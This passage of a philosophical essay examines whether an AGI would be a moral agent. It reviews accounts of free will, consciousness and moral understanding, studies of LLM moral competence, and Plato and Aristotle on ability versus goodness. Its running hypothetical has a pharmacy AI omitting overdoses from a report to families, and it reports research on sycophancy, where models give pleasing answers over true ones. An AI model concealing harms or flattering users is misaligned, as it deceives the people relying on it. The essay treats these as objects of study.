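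List sees no obstacle in principle to an AI system meeting the conditions for moral agency, and even regards companies as AI systems whose hardware is social. But this doesn't support the claim that every sufficiently intelligent system is a moral agent, because List finds "a big gap" between pursuing goals, which animals and many programs do, and moral agency, which engineers would have to design in explicitly. List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system, or at least a legal representative, is fit to be held responsible. Checking for this would be unnecessary if the claim were true.

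The precedent has a weakness, because a company can discuss its duties only if some of its staff can. List replies that how a company comes to be conversable doesn't matter, as long as the company as a whole is. That may well be right, but there is no example of a company that is conversable when none of its parts is.

Control raises a more practical difficulty. In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) applies a slightly earlier version of these conditions to language models. Dai allows that a model choosing between two texts might face a morally significant choice and might be able to judge which text is better. For many kinds of harm, though, the model may be unable to act on its judgement, and so lack the control that responsibility requires. How much a model controls depends on what people have connected it to. The pharmacy system can order stock and file reports, so it controls more than a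 chatbot does. If the company had blocked its messages to the wards, it would control less but be just as intelligent.

### Having principles of one's own

Lu requires more than responsiveness to reasons. Lu lists moral reasoning, intention and reflection, and all three must concern principles that the system has worked out for itself and can revise. By this standard, a system has no ethics of its own if it only produces good moral verdicts, or avoids harm because its designers trained it to.

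Lu supports the account with an analogy from board games. When the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers credited brute-force search and human-written rules for evaluating positions, and few thought it had any insight into chess. Judgements changed with AlphaGo, which learned Go partly from human play, and its successors, which learned by playing against themselves. These programs found strategies that professionals began to study and adopt, and it became natural to say that the programs understood something about Go. Similarly, Lu argues that a system that applies rules from outside only conforms to morality. If a system developed principles that nobody had supplied, used them in new cases and had something to teach people, the best explanation would be that it had a morality of its own. Lu does not present this as proof that a machine without consciousness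 can be moral.

The analogy fails at an important point because ethics has no final score. People came to respect AlphaGo's strange moves because the moves won games. When a machine proposes a strange moral principle, people cannot tell in the same way whether it has found something they missed or made a mistake. Lu's standard may also be too high for a test of moral agency, though Lu did not design it as one. A pharmacist who tells the truth because her parents raised her to, and who has never derived the principle from anything, is surely a moral agent.

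Formosa and colleagues also worry about where a system's values come from. An autonomous agent, in their sense, sets its own goals, chooses from a decent range of worthwhile options, and can examine and revise its values. They argue that present AI systems resemble people who grew up under severe oppression, because others imposed values on them that they cannot criticize. They even deny that these systems have the basic agency of a bacterium, because designers fixed the systems' objectives in advance. The contrast with bacteria is hard to sustain, since a bacterium did not choose to pursue survival either, but the point about revising values is more serious.

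General intelligence does not guarantee this kind of autonomy. In OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems" are systems that work without supervision, and a system could do that for years toward a goal it never questioned.

A moral agent may not need to be the source of its own values. The philosopher Susan Wolf describes JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up admiring his father and becomes just like him. JoJo reflects on his values and endorses them completely. Wolf thinks he is not responsible for his cruelty, because his upbringing left him unable to see that it is wrong. She compares his condition to legal insanity. Many other people also got their values from their parents, but they are responsible because they can recognize and correct their mistakes. If Wolf is right, being trained by engineers does not in itself exempt a system from responsibility, but training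 that left it unable to see what was wrong with that training would.

### Free choice

Kenneth Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* describes a widely held view that a moral agent needs the capacity to know right from wrong and the capacity to choose freely. The first requires moral concepts, an understanding of basic principles, and the ability to recognize the facts that make a principle relevant and to apply it in clear cases. An AGI would have all of these if the competence claim is true. Himma's example of someone who lacks the second capacity is a person injected with a drug that causes uncontrollable anger.

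List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a machine can have free will even if its program determines what it does. On List's account, a system has free will if it acts on something like beliefs and goals, has alternative courses of action open to it, and has causal control over what it does. Causal control means that the system's beliefs and goals make the difference to its actions, so that it would have acted differently with a different intention and the same way with the same intention in similar circumstances.

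List argues that even a deterministic program could meet the requirement of alternatives, because what is possible for a system depends on the level at which it is described. A complete description of its circuits may allow only one next step. A description of its beliefs, goals and options is coarser and fits many different circuit states, so it can allow several. The same holds for people, whose choices do not appear in a description of the states of their neurons. On this view, saying that a system has free will requires good reason to think that the coarser description explains its behaviour better than the finer one. A simple chess computer fails this test because a rule that assigns a move to each position explains its play just as well.

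Most AGIs would presumably pass this test, because nobody could explain how a system runs a pharmacy by describing its circuits. One might object that this reflects the limits of observers and has nothing to do with freedom. List treats the need for another kind of explanation as evidence of a real capacity, much as physicists accept that gravity is real because they cannot explain their observations without it.

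List's account is unlikely to satisfy those who think determinism rules out free will. They are a minority, since almost 60 per cent of the professional philosophers in a survey List cites think the two are compatible, and anyone who denies that free will exists must also deny it to the pharmacist. But even if every AGI has free will in List's sense, that is not enough to establish the agency claim. List thinks great apes probably have it too, and they are not morally responsible for what they do.

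### Whether a moral agent has to feel anything

Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that both capacities require consciousness. Véliz (2021) argues for a similar conclusion in *Moral zombies*. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but without experiences. Véliz regards algorithms as functional zombies, and argues that only someone who knows from experience what pain is can understand what it means to inflict it. An algorithm that feels nothing has at most a list of values, perhaps with numerical weights. It cannot value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons.

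If Véliz is right, the agency claim is true only if general intelligence requires consciousness, and the usual definitions of AGI do not require consciousness. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) reports a 2020 survey in which about 50 per cent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, while 22 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. Those who accept this possibility need not think that every AGI would be conscious, which the agency claim would require.

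Semler argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness by examining four capacities, the first of which is action. To act intentionally, a being needs beliefs, desires and intentions, and people have many of these without feeling anything in particular. For example, a traveller who believes that Switzerland is a country packs a passport without any special experience of believing it. The philosopher John Searle held, however, that an unconscious state counts as a belief only because its owner could become conscious of it, which would mean that a being that is never conscious has no beliefs. Semler can point out that the leading theories define belief by what it represents, by the behaviour it makes sense of or by its causal role, and that none of these definitions involves feeling. Searle could still be right, but he needs an unusual theory of belief.

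A moral agent also needs moral concepts. Toddlers can act, but they are not moral agents because they do not yet have concepts such as wrongness. For Semler, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without moral emotions. He compares a being without them to a blind person who identifies colours with a device that measures light but misses the connections between colours and moods. Semler answers that the blind person still has the concept of red, and can learn that blue calms people and even why it does. Semler's position seems stronger, because nobody grasps any concept completely, and a system that knew everything about pain except how it feels would still know that people want to avoid it and that causing it is usually wrong.

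Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons more finely than Fischer and Ravizza do. If a man's quickest way home would injure a bystander, he has to notice that the injury matters morally, treat it as a reason not to go that way, and be able to change his route because of it. Véliz objects that a moral agent must also "feel the pull" of such reasons. Semler thinks this mistakes the way people usually respond to reasons for the only way. Feelings often help people notice what matters, but fear and self-interest also mislead them, and people sometimes do the right thing against all their feelings. If someone made a long series of sensible moral decisions and then turned out to have felt nothing, few would conclude that reasons had played no part in those decisions.

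The last and hardest step is moral understanding. Somebody who follows a moral rulebook may give every reason its proper weight without seeing why it has that weight. Semler draws on the philosopher Alison Hills, who describes understanding as a set of abilities, including following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. It seems that a system could do all of these without feeling. Véliz objects that people must have some experience of pleasure and pain to build on, even if they need not have suffered every kind of pain. Semler replies that people understand why it is wrong to harm octopuses without any idea of what an octopus's suffering is like, and that a man can understand the moral significance of what women go through at work without having gone through it.

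These examples do not fully answer the objection, because everyone in them has felt something. Semler admits this, and also that the existence of a being that understands without any experience is somewhat speculative. But Véliz's position also has a difficulty. If experiencing pain gives people moral knowledge that nothing else can, a system without that experience should make mistakes that people don't, and tests could in principle find them. If the system makes no such mistakes, Véliz has to explain why the missing experience matters to whether others can blame it. The most promising answer is that a being without feelings cannot *care* about what it knows. This shifts the dispute from understanding to motivation, and Semler holds that a system could want others to be well off without feeling anything.

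A different defence of the consciousness requirement starts from blame. Philosophers in the tradition of Peter Strawson understand holding someone responsible in terms of emotions such as resentment and guilt, and Semler concedes that they will not find the four steps convincing. If the purpose of blame is to make wrongdoers feel guilty, blaming a machine that feels nothing is pointless. But people also blame others to insist on a standard, demand an explanation or get them to change. They blame companies for all these reasons, even though any guilt is felt by the directors and not by the company itself.

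Sparrow's objection in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021) is more about having a life than having feelings. Following Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of whoever makes it. A nurse who has sat with many frightened parents can say "they need to hear this tonight" with an authority that the same words on a screen would lack. No test of general intelligence measures whether a system has such a life, so an AGI could lack one. But this seems necessary for moral authority, which requires more than moral agency does. Few people would go to an eighteen-year-old for moral wisdom, but they would still blame one for covering up an overdose.

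### Which conditions an AGI would meet

| Condition | Does it follow from being an AGI? | The pharmacy system |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting, acting unprompted and adapting (Floridi and Sanders) | Yes, or very nearly | Meets it |
| Acting on beliefs and goals (List, Semler) | Yes, if beliefs and goals need no consciousness | Meets it on the same assumption |
| Knowing right from wrong (Himma) | Only if the competence claim is true | Depends on whether it sees that the families ought to know |
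| Being able to act on moral reasons (Fischer and Ravizza) | Disputed; no, if designers can cut its judgements off from its actions | Unknown until someone examines how it makes decisions |
| Control over the outcome (List, Dai) | No; it depends on what the system has access to | Has it if it can contact the wards |
| Free choice (Himma, List) | Disputed; probably yes in List's sense | Probably has it in List's sense |
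| Examining and revising its own values (Lu, Formosa and colleagues) | No | Unknown |
| Moral understanding (Semler, Véliz) | Disputed | Disputed, even if it can explain why silence is wrong |
| Consciousness (Himma, Véliz) | No; whether moral agency needs it is disputed | Unknown |
| A life that gives its words authority (Sparrow) | No, but moral agency probably does not need it | Lacks it, or has very little |

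Suppose the pharmacy system files its monthly report without mentioning the overdoses, and the parents find out. An investigator who accepted Fischer and Ravizza's account would ask whether the system had recognized the families' claim, and whether any reason of that kind could have changed what it did. Its past behaviour might help answer the second question. If it had once told a ward about an error that the company wanted to keep quiet, because a patient was in danger, then moral reasons can affect its actions. If only instructions had ever changed its behaviour, the parents would have little ground for blaming it, however well it writes about honesty.

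The investigator would also check whether the system could have reached the wards at all. If the company had blocked its messages, the company caused the silence. If the system could send messages and had the other capacities, the parents could properly blame the system on List's account, but on Véliz's account only if it was also conscious. On either account they could still blame the company, because the system's guilt would not excuse the people who ran it and wanted the error kept quiet.

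## Giving the right moral answer and judging for the right reasons

Suppose a hospital's managers test whether their pharmacy system can make moral judgements by describing the overdoses to it and asking what the company should do. Like a good ethicist, the system advises telling the families, starting tonight with the child who has weak kidneys. But it may have given this answer only because, in its training text, words like "children" and "medication error" usually come shortly before advice to disclose. If so, it might give the same advice when a nurse had caught the error before any child took a dose, and needlessly frighten a dozen families.

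The managers have seen what Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs. They wanted to see moral competence, the ability to produce such outputs on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The distinction comes from *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, an article in *Nature* by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. It matters in practice because good answers in tested cases are weak evidence of good answers in untested ones. A system that responds to the considerations themselves should keep giving good answers when the case changes.

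This definition of competence does not require feeling or motive. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also describes a stronger sense, in which only agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others are morally competent, which excludes present LLMs. In that sense, the claim that a system is morally competent would include most of the claim that it is a moral agent, so the weaker definition is more useful here.

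### What makes competence hard to test

Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles, one of which they call the facsimile problem. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. LLMs have learned from most of what people have published about ethics, including the standard test questions and the commentary on them, so a good answer to a famous dilemma is weak evidence of understanding.

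As a remedy, Haas and colleagues propose adversarial testing with new cases that a mere imitator would probably get wrong. In their example, a man's father donates sperm so that the man and his wife can have a child. The man will then be the child's half-brother as well as its father, because the donor is the biological father of both. This sounds like incest, and a model could easily repeat the usual objections that the children of close relatives are more likely to inherit diseases and that sex within families often involves abuse. Neither objection applies, because the wife is not related to the donor and nobody has sex with a relative. A model that condemned the donation on these grounds would be responding to its resemblance to incest. But a model might also object for better reasons, such as the pressure that a father's offer can put on his son, so its reasons are better evidence of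 whether it is merely imitating than its verdict is.

Another test is to argue with the model. Developers train LLMs partly on people's ratings of their answers, and *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that this has led models to give pleasing answers at the expense of true ones, a tendency called sycophancy. Haas and colleagues would check whether a model gives up an appropriate answer when a user disputes it, or reaches one only after the user supplies the evidence. They would also repeat questions in different formats. Their article, as quoted by the university news site UAB Reporter (2026), describes a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the questions were multiple choice or called for a brief open-ended reply.

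The obstacle they call moral multidimensionality is that many considerations interact. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when planning a surprise party, and it is no worse on a Monday than on a Tuesday. Testers can therefore change one detail of a case at a time to check whether a judge responds to the details that matter and ignores the rest, as a competent judge should. In the pharmacy case, the judge should consider the size of the overdose but not the colour of the packaging. Nobody can test every combination, though, since even ten details with two possible values each give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of a case.

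May, a philosopher who co-wrote the article, thinks no clever test can remove the obstacle of pluralism. Moral standards differ between cultures and professions, while a few companies supply the same models to everyone. Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures, and want models to work with several sets of values. Present models seem to fall short of this. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real-life dilemmas and found that the models matched people's judgements where most people agreed. Where people disagreed, the models missed much of the disagreement and relied on a narrower range of values. Prompting them to consider more values reduced the gap substantially, so part of the problem may be that models do not use everything they have learned.

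A system that could give a Catholic or a utilitarian answer on request might still have no judgement of its own, but this flexibility doesn't rule out judgement. A hospital chaplain can advise patients of several faiths, and has to judge which considerations matter to each patient.

### The moral Chinese Room

All these tests rely on differences in behaviour, but some philosophers think that even perfect behaviour would not be enough. In 1980 Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. Chinese characters come in, and the rulebook specifies which characters to send out in reply. Outsiders take the replies for those of a native speaker, although the person in the room understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a computer does only what this person does.

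In a moral version of the thought experiment, the incoming papers describe moral problems, and the replies give verdicts and reasons that ethicists admire. The clerk in the room is kind and would phone the families at once on learning of the overdoses. But the clerk does not know that the papers mention children, and the clerk's kindness has no effect on the replies. It would be very strange to say the clerk had judged that the families ought to know.

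The best-known reply is that the clerk is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the clerk could memorize the rulebook, and so become the whole system, and still not understand a word. Philosophers still disagree. Whoever is right, the room's answers in the story are always perfect, even on sperm donation within families, so no test of them could show whether it understands. Haas and colleagues worry about a more ordinary problem, imitation that breaks down in unfamiliar cases, which tests can detect.

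### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) raise a related objection to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They imagine a racist who joins the army to kill people of a race he hates. He happens to fight in a just war and kills only legitimate targets. Although he does what a good soldier would do, they think there is something wrong with sending him if an equally effective soldier without his hatred is available. If so, a person's reasons matter even when their behaviour is faultless.

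Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that a machine cannot act for the right reasons because it does not act for reasons at all. On one theory, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires. On another, it requires the ability to treat a fact as counting in favour of an action. They doubt that machines meet either requirement, but accept that their objection would not apply to a machine that did.

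The example of the racist soldier shows that acting for bad reasons is objectionable, but not that acting for no reasons is. Many people would rather face a machine without hatred than a man full of it. The example better illustrates how two agents can do the same thing for different reasons. Whether a machine can have reasons depends largely on whether beliefs require consciousness, and Semler's argument that they do not seems at least as strong as Searle's argument that they do.

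A 2025 paper from the University of Kansas argues that LLMs can form Kantian maxims but lack practical judgement. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, such as "when an error would embarrass my employer, I will hide it to protect the firm". Kant's test is whether one could will that everyone act on it. This maxim fails because if every firm hid its errors, a firm's silence would reassure nobody and so would no longer protect it. An LLM can easily write out this reasoning.

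Applying principles to a situation is harder. Kant pointed out that rules cannot fully specify how to apply rules, since each rule for applying a rule would need another. He added that a doctor can know many excellent rules and still stumble in applying them. The pharmacy system, for example, could describe its silence as hiding an error to protect the firm, or as sparing families needless alarm about a problem it has already fixed. The second description sounds much better as a general principle, and Kant's test does not show which one fits the facts. To see that the second is wrong, the system has to notice that a child may still be in danger.

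Part of the Kansas argument can therefore be tested experimentally. If practical judgement consists largely in noticing which facts matter, researchers can measure how well models identify them.

### How people judge one another's competence

Defenders of machine competence can reply that we also judge people without inspecting how they reach their decisions. A supervisor assesses a pharmacist's moral judgement by watching for months whether she treats similar cases alike, changes her mind when the facts change, and gives reasons that fit what she does. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* notes that even young children draw context-sensitive distinctions between right and wrong and justify them with reasons. Adults credit children with some moral understanding on this evidence. If consistent behaviour that is sensitive to reasons is enough evidence for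 people, anyone who demands more from a machine should explain why.

There is an explanation, but it only justifies asking for more evidence of the same kind. How strongly a good answer supports competence depends on the ratio

P(good answer | competent) / P(good answer | imitating)

A ten-year-old who explains why it is wrong to break a promise has not read thousands of essays on promising, so imitation is an unlikely explanation and the answer is strong evidence of moral competence. An LLM has learned from those essays. Suppose that a competent model would answer a familiar question well 90 per cent of the time and an imitator 85 per cent. A good answer is then only about 1.06 times as likely to come from the competent model as from the imitator, so it is almost no evidence of competence. If the competent model would still succeed 90 per cent of the time on a new adversarial case, but the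 imitator only 30 per cent, a good answer is three times as likely from the competent model. A series of such cases could justify the same confidence in a machine that people have in one another. Searle would not accept this, since he thought that people's brains give them something that no program has, but a hospital could not use his argument to tell a good system from a bad one.

### From twelve cases to a thousand

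Until recently, most tests revealed little about models' reasons for their moral judgments. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethics of LLMs. All but one tested models' verdicts, and three quarters compared those verdicts with a reference answer. Only one paper required models to pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information.

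Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, explain the trouble with verdicts by comparing ethics to arithmetic. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to sums would have to reproduce their mistakes. They therefore asked six LLMs and members of the public to say which features of a case mattered, how much and why, what followed from them, and what else one would need to know. Then 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs, without being told which came from a machine. From these comparisons the researchers estimated a strength β for each source of answers, where the probability that assessors prefer source i to source j is

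1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

The first experiment used twelve cases from published work. With the human answers set at 0, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying the relevant features, meaning assessors would prefer its answer to a human one about 58 per cent of the time. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five questions. The second experiment used twelve new cases with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last with −0.35, meaning assessors would prefer its answer about 41 per cent of the time. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

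These results are now mostly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. The study also used only twelve cases, and Kilov and colleagues picked the best human answer to each case but took the first answer from each model. The second set of cases was new and also contained irrelevant detail, so either the detail or the lack of familiar material may have hurt the models' performance.

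Chiu, Lee and colleagues built a much larger test, *MoReBench* (2025). For 1,000 dilemmas, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid, and weighted each by importance. Another LLM checked the models' reasoning against the criteria. Lazar reports in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the best models scored roughly 60 to 70 per cent. Across all the models tested, the reasoning met on average about four fifths of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those on weighing considerations against one another.

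The scores barely correlated with the models' results in mathematics, coding and general reasoning (coefficients between −0.25 and 0.22). This seems to count against the competence claim, because abler models should have scored higher if general ability brought moral reasoning with it. But the judge could mark only written reasoning, and Chiu and colleagues suspect that larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The marking was also severe. Experts tried to write high-quality analyses of 30 of the dilemmas, and these averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1.

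Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the models and the philosophers had done different tasks. The models analysed each dilemma, while the philosophers listed what an analysis should contain. Zhu and Lazar had models write such lists for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists covered.

| Model | Score for its own analysis (%) | Share of the philosophers' criteria that its list covered (%) |
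|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The last four models are small, yet they did almost as well as the first three at listing considerations. Perhaps it is easy to say what matters in a tidy written dilemma. The scores may also be too high, because a long list will include most of what an expert thought of, and coverage does not penalize padding. The lists do not test whether a model can organize the considerations into a good argument, which Zhu and Lazar distinguish from knowing them.

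They also blame the philosophers' criteria for some of the low scores. The instructions were to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but GPT-5.4 judged 44 per cent of them too specific. It proposed new wording, which a second model reviewed, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Part of this rise is probably justified, because some of the criteria did demand several things at once. But it is awkward to let models decide which expert standards are too strict for models. After the changes, even Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89, so the test barely separated strong models from weak ones.

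In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) test moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. Their test needs no judge, and they compare using LLMs to judge other LLMs' moral sensitivity to having students "mark each other's homework". They used models to generate 1,000 short cases covering five moral themes, such as care and loyalty, and four social settings. They then added distractions to each case: an emotional anecdote, irrelevant details or a transcript of an unrelated chat. Eight LLMs listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the distractions. Since the distractions do not affect what matters morally, a sensitive model's two lists should have much the same content.

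To compare the lists, the researchers used software that turns each feature into a vector, a long row of numbers representing its meaning. The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The researchers matched each feature with the most similar one in the other list and averaged the similarities. The mean ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the eight models, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. A tiny model included as a check scored at about the level of unrelated cases in several conditions, so the method can detect failure.

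Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could pass this test by listing harm, honesty and fairness for every case. Such a model would also give identical lists for unrelated cases, but the eight models did not, so they were evidently responding to the particular case. The test cannot show that they picked the right features, since a model can make the same mistake twice. For that, Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with people on cases without distractions.

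Distractions may still affect what models conclude. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw and colleagues combined moral scenarios with mild emotional stories, and Zhu and Lazar report that the models' judgements shifted by more than 30 per cent even in fairly clear cases. A system could still list the same features after a cheerful story, including the families' claim to know, but give that claim less weight. People might do no better. The study drew on situationism, the view in psychology that trivial features of a situation can sway people's moral conduct.

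Competent judges also respond to changes that do matter. Lazar describes an experiment with 100 "ladders", each made up of seven versions of a statement, with each version containing more of something worth choosing than the last. Models had to choose between each version and 30 other statements. A coherent chooser should pick the higher versions at least as often as the lower ones. The best models could usually tell which version was better, with rankings that matched the intended order about 97 per cent of the time, but their choices scored between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence.

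### Solved, or not yet shown

Lazar concludes from this work that "local moral competence", reasoning well about one case at a time, is "either solved or solvable", at least for written cases. Lazar means analytical competence, the ability to recognize and understand reasons, rather than practical competence, the disposition to act on them. Lazar thinks coherence across many cases still needs work. May, by contrast, told UAB Reporter that he does not believe current AI systems have moral competence, though future ones might. He objects to talk of AI's "moral expertise" because it presumes a capacity that nobody can yet test for.

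Lazar's group and May disagree less than their verdicts suggest. Lazar's group assesses whether a model's answer is reasonable and well argued, while May asks whether the considerations in the answer are what produced it. Suppose the pharmacy system writes that the company should tell the families because they have a claim to know. If it would have recommended disclosure even without such a claim, the stated reason did not produce the recommendation. Lazar lists whether LLMs act for the right reasons as an open question, and Zhu and Lazar say that their results do not settle it.

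On the evidence so far, Lazar seems right that good models can find the relevant considerations in a written case, even a new one, but May also seems right that nobody has shown that their verdicts depend on those considerations the way a competent person's do. The optimistic results since 2025 come largely from one research group, and others read the evidence differently. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), for example, argues that LLM agents lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment with any set of values.

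How far this supports the competence claim depends on what a moral judgement requires. If it requires only a sound verdict with sound reasons attached, LLMs already do about as well as people on many written cases, and an AGI built from them would be unlikely to do worse. If the reasons must also produce the verdict, the claim remains unproven even for the best systems.

On either reading, the measurements cannot show that every AGI must have the ability. They may even suggest that the ability has little to do with general intelligence. LLaMA 3.2 3B is far from an AGI, yet its lists covered 81 per cent of what the philosophers thought important, presumably because it learned from human writing. An AGI that had learned mostly by trial and error in simulated worlds would lack that training, and might run a pharmacy very well without knowing that it had a duty to phone the families.

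## Why the ability to act well is not the same as being good

Even an AGI that knew it had a duty to phone the families might not phone them. People have long asked whether knowing how to act well makes a person good. In Plato's *Lesser Hippias*, Socrates discusses this question with Hippias, a travelling teacher who boasts that he once went to the Olympic games wearing only things he had made himself.

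### Doing wrong on purpose

Hippias thinks Achilles is a better man than Odysseus, because Odysseus says false things on purpose and Achilles does so only unintentionally. Socrates asks him who would be best at giving false answers about 3 times 700. Someone who knew no arithmetic and tried to lie might say 2,100 by accident, whereas Hippias, who can calculate, could give a wrong answer every time. So the person best able to lie about numbers is also the person best able to tell the truth about them.

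Socrates then goes through other abilities. A runner who runs slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who cannot go any faster. An archer who misses on purpose is a better archer than one who misses by mistake, and a doctor who harms a patient deliberately has more medical skill than one who does it through incompetence. Hippias agrees each time. He also agrees that justice must be a power, or knowledge, or both, which commits him to this argument:

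1. Justice is an ability, a kind of knowledge, or both.
2. With any ability or kind of knowledge, whoever errs on purpose is better at it than whoever errs by mistake.
3. So whoever does injustice on purpose is more just than whoever does it by mistake.

Hippias cannot accept this conclusion, and Socrates admits that he cannot either. Hippias points out that the law is much harsher on deliberate wrongs than accidental ones. A pharmacist who miscounts tablets needs training, but one who deliberately counts out too few so that he can sell the rest should be prosecuted.

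Socrates concludes only that the person who does wrong voluntarily, "if there be such a man", is the good man. Elsewhere in Plato he holds that nobody does wrong willingly, so there may be no such man. Stefou, in *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?*, defends the dialogue by arguing that the just man refuses to do injustice because he does not wish to. That seems true of just people, but it explains their conduct by what they want rather than by what they can do. Justice is then more than an ability, unless knowing what is just somehow guarantees wanting to do it.

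Aristotle rejects the argument in *Metaphysics*, objecting that being able to deceive people does not make someone a deceiver. He also thinks Socrates chose misleading examples, such as the claim that voluntarily lame feet are better than involuntarily lame ones. A man who limps voluntarily is only imitating a limp. If he had really made himself lame on purpose, he would presumably be worse than someone who was lame by misfortune, and Aristotle thinks the same is true of moral character. A pharmacist who lies to a family about an overdose is being dishonest, not just imitating it.

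### Abilities that run both ways

Aristotle also explains why abilities cannot be the whole of goodness. He observes that a hot object can only heat things, but medical knowledge can produce both disease and health, because anyone who knows what health is also knows what it is to lack it. Greek doctors thought of health as the correct balance of elements in the body, so whoever knew how to restore the balance also knew how to upset it.

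Something has to settle which of the two a doctor will produce. Aristotle argues that it cannot be the knowledge:

1. A hot object necessarily heats whatever it meets that can become hot.
2. If medical knowledge worked in the same way, a doctor who met a patient would necessarily produce both health and disease.
3. Nobody can produce both in the same patient at once.
4. So something other than the knowledge decides, namely desire or choice.

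Many scholars take Aristotle to mean that the doctor's knowledge is itself a power to heal and to harm. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) argues that this knowledge is only a power to understand health and disease. To change anything in a patient, the doctor also needs a desire and some deliberation about means. The paper quotes W. D. Ross, a translator of Aristotle, who says the results differ because the knowledge is accompanied by a desire to cure in one case and a desire to kill in the other. On both readings, knowing what doctors know is not enough to predict what they will do.

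Aristotle says that medical knowledge concerns health directly and disease only indirectly. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* explains that this is a point about definitions. There are countless ways to be ill, and all they have in common is a lack of health, so a definition of disease has to mention health. This doesn't mean that medical knowledge inclines people to heal, just as having to mention genuine prescriptions when defining a forged one doesn't discourage people from forging them.

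In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes justice as a state of character that leads people to act justly and to want to. The same science covers opposites, he says, but a state of character does not produce opposite results, just as health makes people walk in a healthy way, not an unhealthy one. He adds that we praise or blame people for being well or badly disposed towards anger, not for being able to feel it. If he is right, the argument that trapped Hippias fails at its first premise, because justice draws on abilities and knowledge but also includes a settled tendency to use them justly.

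Aristotle writes that in a craft, someone who errs on purpose is preferable to someone who errs by accident, but that the reverse is true of practical wisdom and the virtues. By practical wisdom he means the ability to deliberate well about how to live. He distinguishes it from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever aim one has, which is praiseworthy if the aim is noble and "mere smartness" if it is bad.

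On Aristotle's account, nobody can have practical wisdom without being good, so an AGI that had it would be good. But the competence claim doesn't require practical wisdom, since it only compares an AGI with people, and few people are practically wise. The claim is about something much closer to a lesser ability that Aristotle calls understanding. Practical wisdom involves commands about what to do, while understanding involves only judgment, for instance when somebody else describes a problem and wants an opinion.

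Aristotle expects the ability to act well and goodness to be found in the same people. He thinks that pleasure and pain corrupt people's judgment of what is worth aiming at, though not their judgment of geometry, so a bad person will tend to judge badly as well. This is plausible for human beings, but a machine that felt neither pleasure nor pain would not be corrupted in this way. It might judge correctly what was worth aiming at and still aim at something else.

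### Doing the right thing for the right reason

A pupil can write a grammatical sentence by luck or from dictation, but Aristotle says the pupil is a grammarian only if the sentence comes from their own knowledge of grammar. To act justly, a person must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from "a firm and unchangeable character". Aristotle says that knowledge is the only one of these conditions that matters for the crafts, but that it has little or no weight for the virtues, where the other two count for everything.

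Immanuel Kant draws a related distinction in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). In his example, a shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, even a child, because a reputation for fairness is good for business. Kant says that the shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not from duty. He treats his customers fairly only as long as it is profitable.

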